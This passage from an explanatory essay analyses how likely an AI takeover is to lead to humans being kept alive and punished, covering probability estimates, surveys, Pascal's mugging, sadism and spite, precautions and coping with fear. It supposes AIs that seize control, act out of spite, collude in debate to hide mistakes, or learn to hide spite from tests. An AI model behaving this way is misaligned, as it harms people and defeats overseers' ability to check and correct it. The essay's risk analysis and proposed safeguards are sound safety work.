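| All four | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.005 | about ten million |

The result is between one in two billion and one in 200. Two people could each choose numbers they can defend and still disagree by a factor of about ten million.

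Motive is the most uncertain condition. Even if everyone agreed on the other three, their estimates could differ by a factor of 2,000 over motive alone. Training on human writing and orders from human rulers both make some goals much more likely than others. If AIs acquired their goals at random instead, the low end for motive could be far lower. The high end would mean that one in 50 controllers wanted people to suffer, which seems like a lot for AIs but perhaps not for dictators.

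Picking a number from the middle of the range can be badly misleading. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 under the first and one in a million under the second. The average is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the first theory. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is much lower, at about one in 32,000.

The same thing happens with the table. If every value in each row is equally likely on a scale of powers of ten, and the rows vary independently, the median is about one in 600,000 but the average is about one in 38,000. The average depends mostly on the high ends of the ranges, so a small change to them affects it much more than a large change to the low ends.

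Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, studied how uncertainty about the inputs affects models of AI risk in general. He concluded that whether alignment turns out to be easy separates low-risk futures from high-risk ones better than when advanced AI arrives. He also warned that his more radical results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the model's structure. The same caution applies to the table, because the table's structure may be wrong even if every range in it is reasonable.

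### When the conditions depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. In the table, the chance that the controller keeps people alive is an average over all kinds of controller, most of which would have no interest in human suffering. A controller that wants people to suffer needs them alive, so if it has the technology, the chance that it keeps them alive is close to 1. Using the table's low figure of 0.05 for such a controller would make the result about 20 times too small.

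John David Pressman's calculation about a different outcome shows how large this error can get. He asked whether AIs that replaced humanity would have a future worth valuing. He gave an 80% chance that they would be conscious, 90% that there would be many separate minds, and 99% that these minds would care about each other. He also gave 90% that they would get bored with repetition, 80% that they would avoid tampering with their own reward signal, and 90% that they would keep learning. Multiplied together, these come to about 46%.

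He then estimated the chance of the opposite, a future in which nothing of value survives, by multiplying the chances of failure:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

This calculation assumes the six failures are independent. But an AI built around one crude goal might fail in all six ways for the same reason. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the chance of all six would equal the chance of the least likely one, 0.01, which is 25,000 times larger than the estimate that assumes independence.

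Even 0.01 may be too low, because Pressman's 99% for caring about each other assumed that the AIs wanted to have fun, and AIs that failed on the other counts presumably wouldn't. Pressman himself thought the result looked "a little extreme" and advised readers to take his figures "seriously but not literally".

The true probability can also be lower than the product if meeting one condition makes another less likely. An AI has most reason to hurt hostages while it is still fighting for control, and an AI in that position may well lose. Suppose 10% of AIs would gain lasting control and 1% would hurt hostages. Multiplying gives 0.1%, but if the two groups barely overlap, the chance of both is close to zero.

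The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, shows how to set out such a calculation properly. He divides the risk of an AI catastrophe into four questions:

- Will people build a sufficiently capable AI?
- If so, will someone deliberately use it to do something catastrophic?
- If so, will someone instead make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned?
- If either happens, will existing defences protect us?

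The two middle questions describe alternative routes, so their probabilities add, minus any overlap, while the probabilities of the other steps multiply. For example, if the two routes were independent and had chances of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one would be 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

Bengio also assumes that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way, so the answer is the risk if nobody does anything about it. That could be much higher than the risk we actually face. People who agree about how AI works can still give very different numbers if only some of them assume that governments will step in.

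Some people distrust long chains of this kind altogether. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which estimates risk in stages, suggests that the "multiple-stage fallacy" explains why the commenter's estimate differs from his. The fallacy is to divide an event into many stages, doubt each one a little, and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny result. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, and 20 give about 1%, even if the extra stages only split the old ones more finely. Estimating the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened avoids this. A world where they have happened may be very different from ours. For example, if an AI has already taken over and kept people alive for no obvious reason, it is much more likely to want something from them than an AI chosen at random.

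### When an estimate leaves out a route

An estimate that considers only one source of the motive to punish will be too low. Suppose an AI acting for itself has a 20% chance of gaining lasting control and, if it does, a one in 10,000 chance of wanting people to suffer. Suppose a cruel ruler with an obedient AI has only a 2% chance of gaining lasting control but, if that happens, a one in 100 chance of wanting people to suffer.

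AI acting for itself: 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002

Human ruler: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

With these invented numbers, someone who thought only about the AI's own goals would miss 91% of the total. The remaining conditions can also differ between routes. For instance, a ruler may die or change his mind, while a spiteful AI may keep its goal.

One LessWrong commenter left out a scenario in this way and then corrected himself. The only case he could think of in which an AI would torture large numbers of people for a very long time was a threat made during a conflict with a compassionate AI. He suggested odds of one in a million or one in a billion. Another user asked whether a language model might imitate the human wish for revenge. The commenter hadn't seriously considered this, and agreed that it raised the risk above one in a million. He still thought good outcomes were far more likely.

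A long list of routes can also make an estimate too high. Anyone who assigns 1% to every route they can't rule out will soon reach an alarming total, so they need to justify each 1% as they would any other estimate. Twenty such routes give a combined chance of about 18%.

Giving 50% to every unknown is worse, because not knowing whether something is true doesn't make it as likely as not. In the same discussion, a user put the chance that language models suffer at 50% and the chance that they would want revenge at 50%, and so arrived at a 25% chance of the feared outcome. The same rule would give 50% each to an AI that wanted only revenge, one that wanted only to be left alone and one that wanted only to write music, which add up to 150%. The user's calculation also leaves out whether such an AI would ever gain control and whether its wish would last.

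### Published estimates

Very few people have published a number for s-risks, and those who have were usually estimating something broader or narrower than the punishment scenario.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Severe suffering on an astronomical scale, from any cause | About as probable as extinction |
| 80,000 Hours | All s-risks | Very low, and much lower than extinction |
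| Yudkowsky and Soares | Whether a superintelligent AI would kill people or keep them alive | Death "overwhelmingly more likely" |
| Greenblatt (2025) | Fates worse than death after an AI takeover | Possible, but no number |
| Christiano, as a LessWrong user recalls his view | Someone intentionally creates a significant amount of suffering | About 1% |
| A participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's reversed reward | A bug makes an AI pursue the opposite of human values | About one in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten |

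The estimates in the first two rows seem to contradict each other. Both include suffering that nobody intended, so neither is much help in estimating how often an AI would keep humans alive to punish them. The 1% attributed to Christiano is second-hand. It is about intentional suffering, but it also counts victims who aren't human and suffering that doesn't last.

In the online thread *How likely are s-risks*, someone asked whether AI safety researchers had any informed sense of how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. The main respondent gave no number and said there was no consensus, but that people commonly regarded s-risks as very unlikely compared with either extinction or success. The respondent thought this attitude came from a time when researchers imagined an AI as a machine maximising a single goal, which would aim to make people suffer only if that goal were exactly reversed.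 The respondent now found other routes more plausible, and worried most about a sadistic person controlling an obedient superintelligence.

Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* quotes Brian Tomasik as 52% confident that AI under human control would lead to less expected suffering than AI outside it. This figure compares two kinds of future and is not a probability of disaster. It is consistent with the punishment scenario having a one in ten chance or a one in a trillion chance. It does show that a specialist in the subject could barely decide which kind of future would be worse.

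### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers have collected thousands of answers about disaster, but they group this scenario with others. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machines with human-level abilities would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those words could cover anything from mass unemployment to what happens in Ellison's story.

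A later series of surveys asks researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a site where people bet play money on future events, reproduces the question. The researchers' median answer for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Endless captivity would surely count as extremely bad, but the question does not separate it from extinction.

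The 2023 survey also asked about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question covers the punishment scenario, since captives held for centuries would be severely disempowered. It also covers many futures in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything.

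These answers do set an upper limit. Someone who gives 5% to all extremely bad outcomes combined can't consistently give more than 5% to the punishment scenario, which is one of them. But they could give it a tenth of that 5% or a billionth, and nobody has asked them for that estimate.

Forecasting projects often measure harm in deaths and money, which suits this scenario badly because a controller that kept everyone alive would score very low on a count of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In answers collected in May and June 2026, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. A hostile takeover would probably qualify, but so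 would a large cyberattack. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares questions from two prediction sites, also focuses on severity.

The question closest to this scenario is in Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*. It asks what probability people should have given in 2023 to humanity being extinct by 2075, or having suffered "a fate worse than extinction", because of AI. The page shows 38%, but this figure combines the two outcomes. It also comes from a small market that can only settle in 2100, through a poll of people considered experts at that time. Bettors who expect humanity to die out, or to spend the century in captivity, can't expect to collect any winnings.

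Estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on what the question covers. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from the one about extinction and disempowerment. The median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to the audience having chosen to attend. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges as answers, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

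Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another unusual group, mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, and half expected such AI by 2030.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than any other factor. In one survey of the general public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one version of the question and one in 15 million under another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they gave and in whether they asked for percentages or odds. The medians differed by a factor of 750,000, so respondents probably didn't have a definite probability in mind beforehand.

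Specialists also disagree widely. Grey and Segerie list the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of AI doom as 99.9%, while one sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the odds of extinction at one in 500,000. Part of the gap arises because people use "doom" to mean different things. Pressman says he sometimes gave 12% in private, but that the word covers at least seven outcomes, from people feeling useless beside machines to torture by an AI. He stopped giving a number in public because he thought others would use it to claim he had agreed to a whole set of policies.

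### Why there is so little to go on

No AI has ever taken over the world, so we have no past cases for calculating how often a takeover leads to lasting punishment. Even if 1,000 independent takeovers had happened and none had led to such punishment, we could be 95% confident only that its chance was below about three in 1,000 per takeover, and we couldn't tell whether it was one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

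The closest historical cases differ from this scenario in motive or technology. DiGiovanni describes catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk as unprecedented and suggests that factory farming may account for a large share of all suffering so far. But farmers don't keep animals alive to make them suffer. Dictators have sometimes been deliberately cruel, but none has had the technology to keep victims alive for centuries, so we don't know how many would have used it.

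Experiments on current AI systems can't establish the probability, because an AI able to take over would probably have been trained differently and might act differently once nobody could correct it. Research specifically on s-risks also began only recently.

Fiction makes the scenario easy to imagine, which can make it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated a related effect on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Their scenario made a better story because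 it included a reason for the break.

A reader who hears that an AI might keep people alive to make them suffer may wonder why it would bother. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" keeps readers from asking this by giving its AI, AM, a grievance and five named prisoners. Each of those details makes the story easier to believe but less probable.

Dread can also lower people's estimates. Some find the idea so unpleasant that they dismiss it without thought, and people tend to underestimate the chance of bad events. Others can't stop thinking about it, which can raise their estimates. Neither reaction is evidence about AI, and because they bias estimates in opposite directions, raising or lowering every estimate wouldn't correct for both.

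Some of the people best placed to analyse the scenario have avoided doing so in public, as Pressman did with torture by an AI and Yudkowsky did with Roko's basilisk. The subject has seriously distressed some readers, including one who wrote that it had turned their life upside down, so a considerate writer might well avoid it.

When experts don't discuss the scenario, its probability is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether they find the idea absurd or frightening. One LessWrong user complained that people were so afraid of the subject that it was hard to evaluate the true probability, which a potential victim would reasonably want to know. The silence also suppresses good objections, because an expert who has found a flaw in the argument for the scenario would have to describe the argument to explain the flaw.

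There may also be pressure to publish numbers that sound moderate. The commenter on Carlsmith's report accuses effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, of habitually understating AI risk in public. For example, the commenter says 80,000 Hours once gave a range of credible estimates that left out the view of most specialists. The commenter based this claim on private correspondence with researchers in 2017, so it's hard to check. People who work on AI risk also have the opposite incentive, since frightening numbers attract attention and funding.

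### The objection that nobody can test it

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) distrust the whole practice of estimating these probabilities. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the futures these papers describe can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. They found that probability calculations were very common, and argue that numbers make speculation look objective and make the people who offer them look like experts. One paper in their review suggested that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, and publishing a figure like that makes it sound irresponsible not to act on it.

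They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what any powerful AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. In most of them, the AI simply grows more capable. Words like "apocalyptic" attract journalists and politicians and draw their limited attention away from harms that AI causes now.

This criticism applies more strongly to the punishment scenario than to extinction, because the punishment scenario has more conditions to meet. It also applies to the table of invented ranges. Quoting the table's average of one in 38,000 as the probability of the scenario would be what Bareis and colleagues object to, since the figure contains no information beyond the guesses.

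A claim that nobody can test may still be true, and "this will never happen" is no easier to test than "this might". Someone who calls the scenario too implausible to consider has also estimated its probability, without giving the estimate or explaining it. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see which one they disagree with. Grey and Segerie accept that there is no objective probability for AI risk in general, but argue that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. Their argument is weaker for this scenario, because thousands of researchers have estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment and hardly any have estimated this one.

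Parts of the argument can also be tested, even if the whole can't. One way to look for spite is to have a model play games in which it can accept a loss to punish a partner. Retraining the model then shows whether the spite lasts. The high end of the range for motive would have to come down if many varied attempts to produce lasting spite failed, and the low end would have to go up if spite appeared often and was hard to remove.

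Forecasters can also be tested. The junior professionals in Epoch AI's survey had predicted how well AI would do on several benchmarks in 2025, and their median forecast was mostly accurate on those related to AI research. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on extremely bad outcomes, because people learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong. Nobody has yet been able to check a prediction about the motives of an AI that rules the world.

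## How much weight to give a risk that cannot be measured

People usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. By this method, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as losing $100 for certain. The method works well for house fires, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn and how much they cost to rebuild. For an AI that keeps people alive to punish them, reasonable estimates of the probability can differ by a factor of millions. The size of the harm is even less certain, because nobody knows how long the captivity would last.

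Suppose such a captivity has begun and will last at least a year. Its average length depends on how quickly the chance of its continuing falls over time. The table compares three invented assumptions about that decline. All three cap the captivity at 5 × 10²¹ years, roughly how long the Sun's total output could sustain eight billion captives.

| Chance of lasting more than *t* years | Chance of lasting more than 1,000 years | Average length |
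|---|---|---|
| 1/*t*² | One in a million | 2 years |
| 1/*t* | One in 1,000 | About 51 years |
| 1/√*t* | About one in 32 | About 140 billion years |

We don't know enough about AI to say which row is closest to the truth. The average in the last row comes almost entirely from captivities that last longer than the present age of the universe. If we multiplied that average by a probability, the result would mostly reflect our own guess about those extreme cases.

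### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Yudkowsky coined in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

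1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. If he had trusted the mugger a thousand times less, the mugger could have made up for it by promising a thousand times as much.

In Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger threatens to simulate and torture people unless he gets the money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail would deal with this version but not with Bostrom's, in which the mugger offers a reward. The policy wouldn't help with the punishment scenario either, because most routes to it don't involve a threat that anyone could refuse.

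The problem can arise without any appeal to magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and supports the request with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. Almost any everyday action has some tiny chance of affecting that future, which might contain an enormous number of people.

The punishment scenario has more support than the mugger's promise. Training has made AI models hostile by accident, and some people say they want a hell to exist. If the scenario's probability were one in 1,000, precautions would be ordinary prudence, but if it were one in 10 quadrillion, we would be in Pascal's position. Even if the probability is much higher than that, a single project may be very unlikely to prevent the disaster. If the chance of the scenario is one in a million and a project would reduce it by 1%, the chance that the project prevents the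 disaster is one in 100 million.

### What it costs to refuse

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding Pascal's conclusion has an uncomfortable consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

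Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to make every exchange and timid to refuse even one, because refusing means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

The same choice arises with suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for a long enough time. A timid person would sometimes refuse to make their possible suffering far shorter if that also made it slightly more likely.

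A natural way to avoid recklessness is to limit how bad any outcome can be. Suppose that no outcome can be worse than 1,000 units. A one in a billion chance of disaster can then never count for more than a millionth of a unit, however long the disaster lasts. But extra suffering eventually hardly matters. If a captivity of *t* years has a badness of 1,000*t* ÷ (*t* + 1,000), the first million years add up to 999 units and the second million add only half a unit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit for suffering, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

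A limit also makes our choices depend on events we can't affect. If the value of good things had a maximum, and enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Similarly, if badness had a limit, enough ancient suffering elsewhere would make preventing more suffering here almost pointless.

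Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But whether a probability is small can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore anything below one in 10,000, and there are five routes to lasting punishment, each with a one in 40,000 chance. We would ignore all five, although together their chance is about one in 8,000. Small risks also add up when many people take them. If 1,000 companies each ignored a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%.

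Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which groups outcomes by how extreme they are and uses the most extreme ones only to break ties. This avoids the problem with the five routes, but it gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold were 1%, it would rank a plan with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe above a completely safe plan that was identical except for a minor disadvantage.

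A third option is to demand stronger evidence for bigger claims. Karnofsky defended a preference for strong evidence over high estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which he addressed to donors who choose charities by explicit formulas. A simple model shows how this can work. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a project's value at *X* with a typical error as large as *X* itself. The best estimate after allowing for the error is:

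*X* ÷ (1 + *X*²)

A claimed value of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. The larger the claimed value, the less it counts, unless the evidence for it also improves. This result depends on assuming that values follow a bell curve, which makes enormous values almost impossible before any evidence is considered. The death tolls of wars and pandemics don't follow a bell curve, since a few of these events cause most of the deaths.

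Someone who takes this approach too far could never learn that an enormous claim was true. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for $5. If we gave his claim a probability smaller than one in a googolplex, we would have to keep disbelieving him even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared in the sky, because no evidence we could collect would outweigh such a low starting probability.

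*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) offers a simpler reply, which is to stop using the formal theory when it gives bad results, since people managed without it for almost all of history. That is a fair reason to refuse Pascal's mugger, but it is less useful to someone dividing a research budget, who still needs some way to choose.

Demanding evidence seems the best of these approaches for the punishment scenario, because experiments on spite can test part of that scenario. Waiting for it is dangerous, though, because the most convincing evidence might come from an AI that people could no longer correct.

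### Suffering or extinction first?

People who give suffering special weight can accept that extinction is far more likely and still give priority to preventing suffering. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance and lasting punishment a one in 100,000 chance. If both risks were equally easy to reduce, punishment would need to be more than 5,000 times as bad to matter more. Some people think centuries of suffering for billions of people would easily be that bad. Others doubt that anyone can make such a comparison, or think a guess of one in 100,000 is too unreliable to guide a decision.

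In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), the philosopher Simon Knutsson argues for giving priority to preventing suffering without relying on this kind of multiplication. He starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others. A driver may reasonably speed, putting pedestrians in slightly more danger, to get an injured person to hospital before the injury causes chronic pain, but it would be wrong to speed just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm for a benefit that doesn't relieve anything bad, particularly if they haven't agreed to the risk and someone else gets the benefit.

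He thinks settling space to create vast numbers of happy people would be a gamble of this kind. If it went badly, the victims probably wouldn't be the same people who would have been happy if it had gone well. Future people also can't consent to the gamble. He therefore concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

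Knutsson counts the deaths in an extinction as billions of personal disasters, but he doesn't think it is a further disaster if happy people never come to exist. He compares their absence to a lifeless planet, which he doesn't consider a tragedy. Many people disagree, because they think a long and flourishing future would be enormously valuable and losing it would be the worst thing about extinction. This disagreement is about values, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on every probability.

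Critics of the view that preventing extinction is good in expectation argue that our descendants might spread wild animals, or simulations of them, to other planets. Even a one in a million chance that they do so on a million planets like Earth adds, on average, one Earth's worth of animal suffering. But this argument multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, as Pascal's mugger does, so anyone who refuses the mugger should be wary of it too.

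The critics also consider what would happen if people died out and another species settled the same part of space. Suppose the probability of this is *p*, and the other species would cause *x* times as much suffering as our descendants. For someone who cares only about suffering, human survival is then better if *p* × *x* is greater than 1. If *p* were one in four, the other species would have to cause more than four times as much suffering. We have no observations of other civilisations from which to estimate either number.

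The critics firmly reject trying to increase the risk of extinction, especially by violence. They argue that this would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, do wrong to people with other values and perhaps bring about other catastrophes. They also accept that they might be mistaken about ethics. Defenders of preventing extinction add that prevention often requires countries to cooperate, which would also make cruel futures less likely.

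Some people hold that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering. If they apply this strictly to risks, any increase in the chance of extreme suffering, however small, outweighs every ordinary benefit. Even a car journey would be hard to justify, because a crash could cause extreme suffering. A more moderate view gives extreme suffering much more weight than other harms but still allows trade-offs.

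A strong concern for suffering doesn't make preventing the punishment of people now alive the first priority. Knutsson points out that if the number of victims is fixed, the suffering is limited compared with a future in which someone can create vast numbers of new minds. He also says we should devote significant resources to reducing suffering that is happening now. Someone in pain today is certain to exist, and we often know how to help them.

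### When reducing sadism could do harm

An action aimed at reducing future suffering can increase it. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay originally written in 2024, examines this risk in efforts to reduce sadists' power. It defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, including suffering that the sadist believes people deserve.

The first concern in the essay is that research and campaigns against sadism could spread the ideas they oppose. It seems very unlikely by default that anyone would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism, so publicity might have more room to raise the risk than to reduce it. But publicity could also persuade people that sadism is horrible and help those with sadistic urges overcome them. The essay suggests checking whether traits like sadism became more or less common after they became well known.

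Reducing sadism could also change who survives and gains power. Suppose sadistic rulers tend to ruin their own projects, so that only 1% gain lasting control, but half of those who do cause suffering on a vast scale. Suppose less sadistic rulers have a 20% chance of gaining lasting control, and 4% of those cause such suffering, perhaps through wars and threats:

Sadistic rulers: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%

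Less sadistic rulers: 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8%

With these invented numbers, making rulers less sadistic increases the total risk. But the extra suffering comes from conflict, and probably little of it would involve keeping people alive to punish them. So reducing sadism still looks helpful against the punishment scenario, unless publicity creates more sadists than the effort removes. It is much less clear whether reducing sadism would lower s-risks as a whole.

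There may also be effects that nobody has thought of. The essay argues that we can't set these aside by assuming that the good and bad ones cancel out. But taken to its conclusion, this objection would count against almost every attempt to influence the distant future, and against doing nothing as well. It is a better reason to prefer modest, reversible measures than to give up.

Sadism and spite should also be considered separately, although they often occur together in people. In the strict sense, a sadist wants the victim to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants to frustrate the victim's desires. Some willingness to retaliate may stop others from bullying an agent, but a wish for others to suffer has no such obvious use.

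### Which precautions are worth taking?

Developers could reduce the pressure towards spite by judging AIs on their own results instead of on whether they beat a rival. Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding AIs for helping each other. In the earlier contest, an AI could work for 3 points or give up 1 to take 5 from its rival. If its reward is its lead over the rival, working earns 3 and sabotage earns 4. Adding a bonus of *w* for each point the rival has lowers the reward for sabotage to 4 − 5*w*, so working earns more if *w* is above 0.2.

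Removing competition between AIs would often take little effort, but some safety methods depend on it. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers so a human judge can spot the mistakes in each. If developers rewarded the two AIs for helping each other, the AIs might agree to hide their mistakes. It makes sense to remove competition that serves no purpose, but to keep it where it helps people check an AI's work.

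Filtering vengeful examples out of all of a model's training data would be expensive. Developers could spend much less by checking only the examples of how an assistant should behave, and by telling the people who write them not to show the assistant retaliating out of spite. Filtering these examples would probably also help most, because in experiments, training on malicious answers in an assistant's voice has made models hostile more reliably than training on dark stories. A filter that is too strict could also remove examples of fair punishment.

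Tests for spite would reduce the guesswork about an AI's motives, which would be useful even without an immediate remedy. But if spite is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 is spiteful, and a test catches 90% of spiteful models but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 55 harmless models for every spiteful one it caught, so developers should study a flagged model more closely before deciding whether to retrain it. Training a model to pass the test could also teach it to hide its spite, so developers should keep some tests out of training.

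Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm. They think it would matter most in an AI whose other goals have gone wrong, but they aren't confident that it is possible in such an AI. To succeed, developers would have to predict which motives a change in training would produce and whether those motives would last. Still, some of the measures take so little effort that even a modest chance of success could justify them.

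Limits on who controls AI address the danger from cruel rulers. Changes in training can't remove that danger if the ruler can retrain the model. Companies could require several people to approve major changes to a powerful model, and independent inspectors could look for secret loyalties. These measures would slow work down, and the inspectors would need access to closely guarded systems. As with a universal law against cruelty, the main danger is that a tyrant takes control of the enforcer. Spreading control reduces that danger but creates more groups that could fight or threaten one another.

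The safest investments, such as protection against coups, would be worthwhile even if the scenario were impossible. Knutsson proposes another, which is to help the victims of wars of aggression or revenge in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage later wars. The benefits are much easier to check than a tiny change in the probability of a distant disaster. However, such broadly appealing measures already have many supporters, so extra money may achieve less there than in a neglected area such as tests for spite.

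### What to do with the fear

Forum users have described nightmares and months of distress over this scenario, but their accounts can't show how common the fear is, because people who aren't troubled by it have little reason to post. Surveys don't show this either. One widely used questionnaire on AI anxiety covers learning to use AI, losing a job to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike robots, but not being kept alive to suffer.

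Nobody can yet keep a person alive for centuries or run a copy of a human brain, and no experiment has found an AI with a lasting wish to make people suffer. Reading or thinking about the scenario doesn't make anyone a target. The argument that it might, known as Roko's basilisk, depends on knowledge nobody has about a future AI. Promising that the scenario can never happen would go beyond the evidence, but calling it likely would go at least as far beyond it.

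Most people should live the same way whether the probability is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, because they would have the same reasons to look after their health, friendships and work. Worrying more doesn't reduce the risk. Someone who wants to help can support one of the precautions above for a few hours a week without thinking about the scenario the rest of the time.

Looking for certainty can make the fear worse. Therapists who treat obsessive fears generally advise against repeatedly asking for reassurance, because the relief is brief and the urge to ask soon returns. Searching forums every night for a lower probability probably works the same way, especially since nobody has a reliable number. Trying to force the thought away doesn't work well either. When the psychologist Daniel Wegner told people in a 1987 experiment not to think of a white bear, they kept thinking of it.

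Randomised trials have found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces excessive worry on average, though it doesn't help everyone. It teaches people to notice the habits that keep worry going and to tolerate uncertainty, so the patient and therapist don't have to agree on the future of AI. The trials mostly involved people with more familiar worries, such as health and money, and there seem to be none on this fear. It is still reasonable to try the therapy, because the habits of checking and rumination look much the same as in other kinds of worry.

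People who work on s-risks generally advise each other to sleep and exercise regularly, find meaning outside the work, and focus on what they can change. This advice is based on experience rather than trials, but it is unlikely to do harm. Anyone whose fear disrupts sleep, work or relationships for more than a couple of weeks should talk to a doctor or therapist, and anyone who has thoughts of suicide should contact a crisis line or the emergency services straight away.
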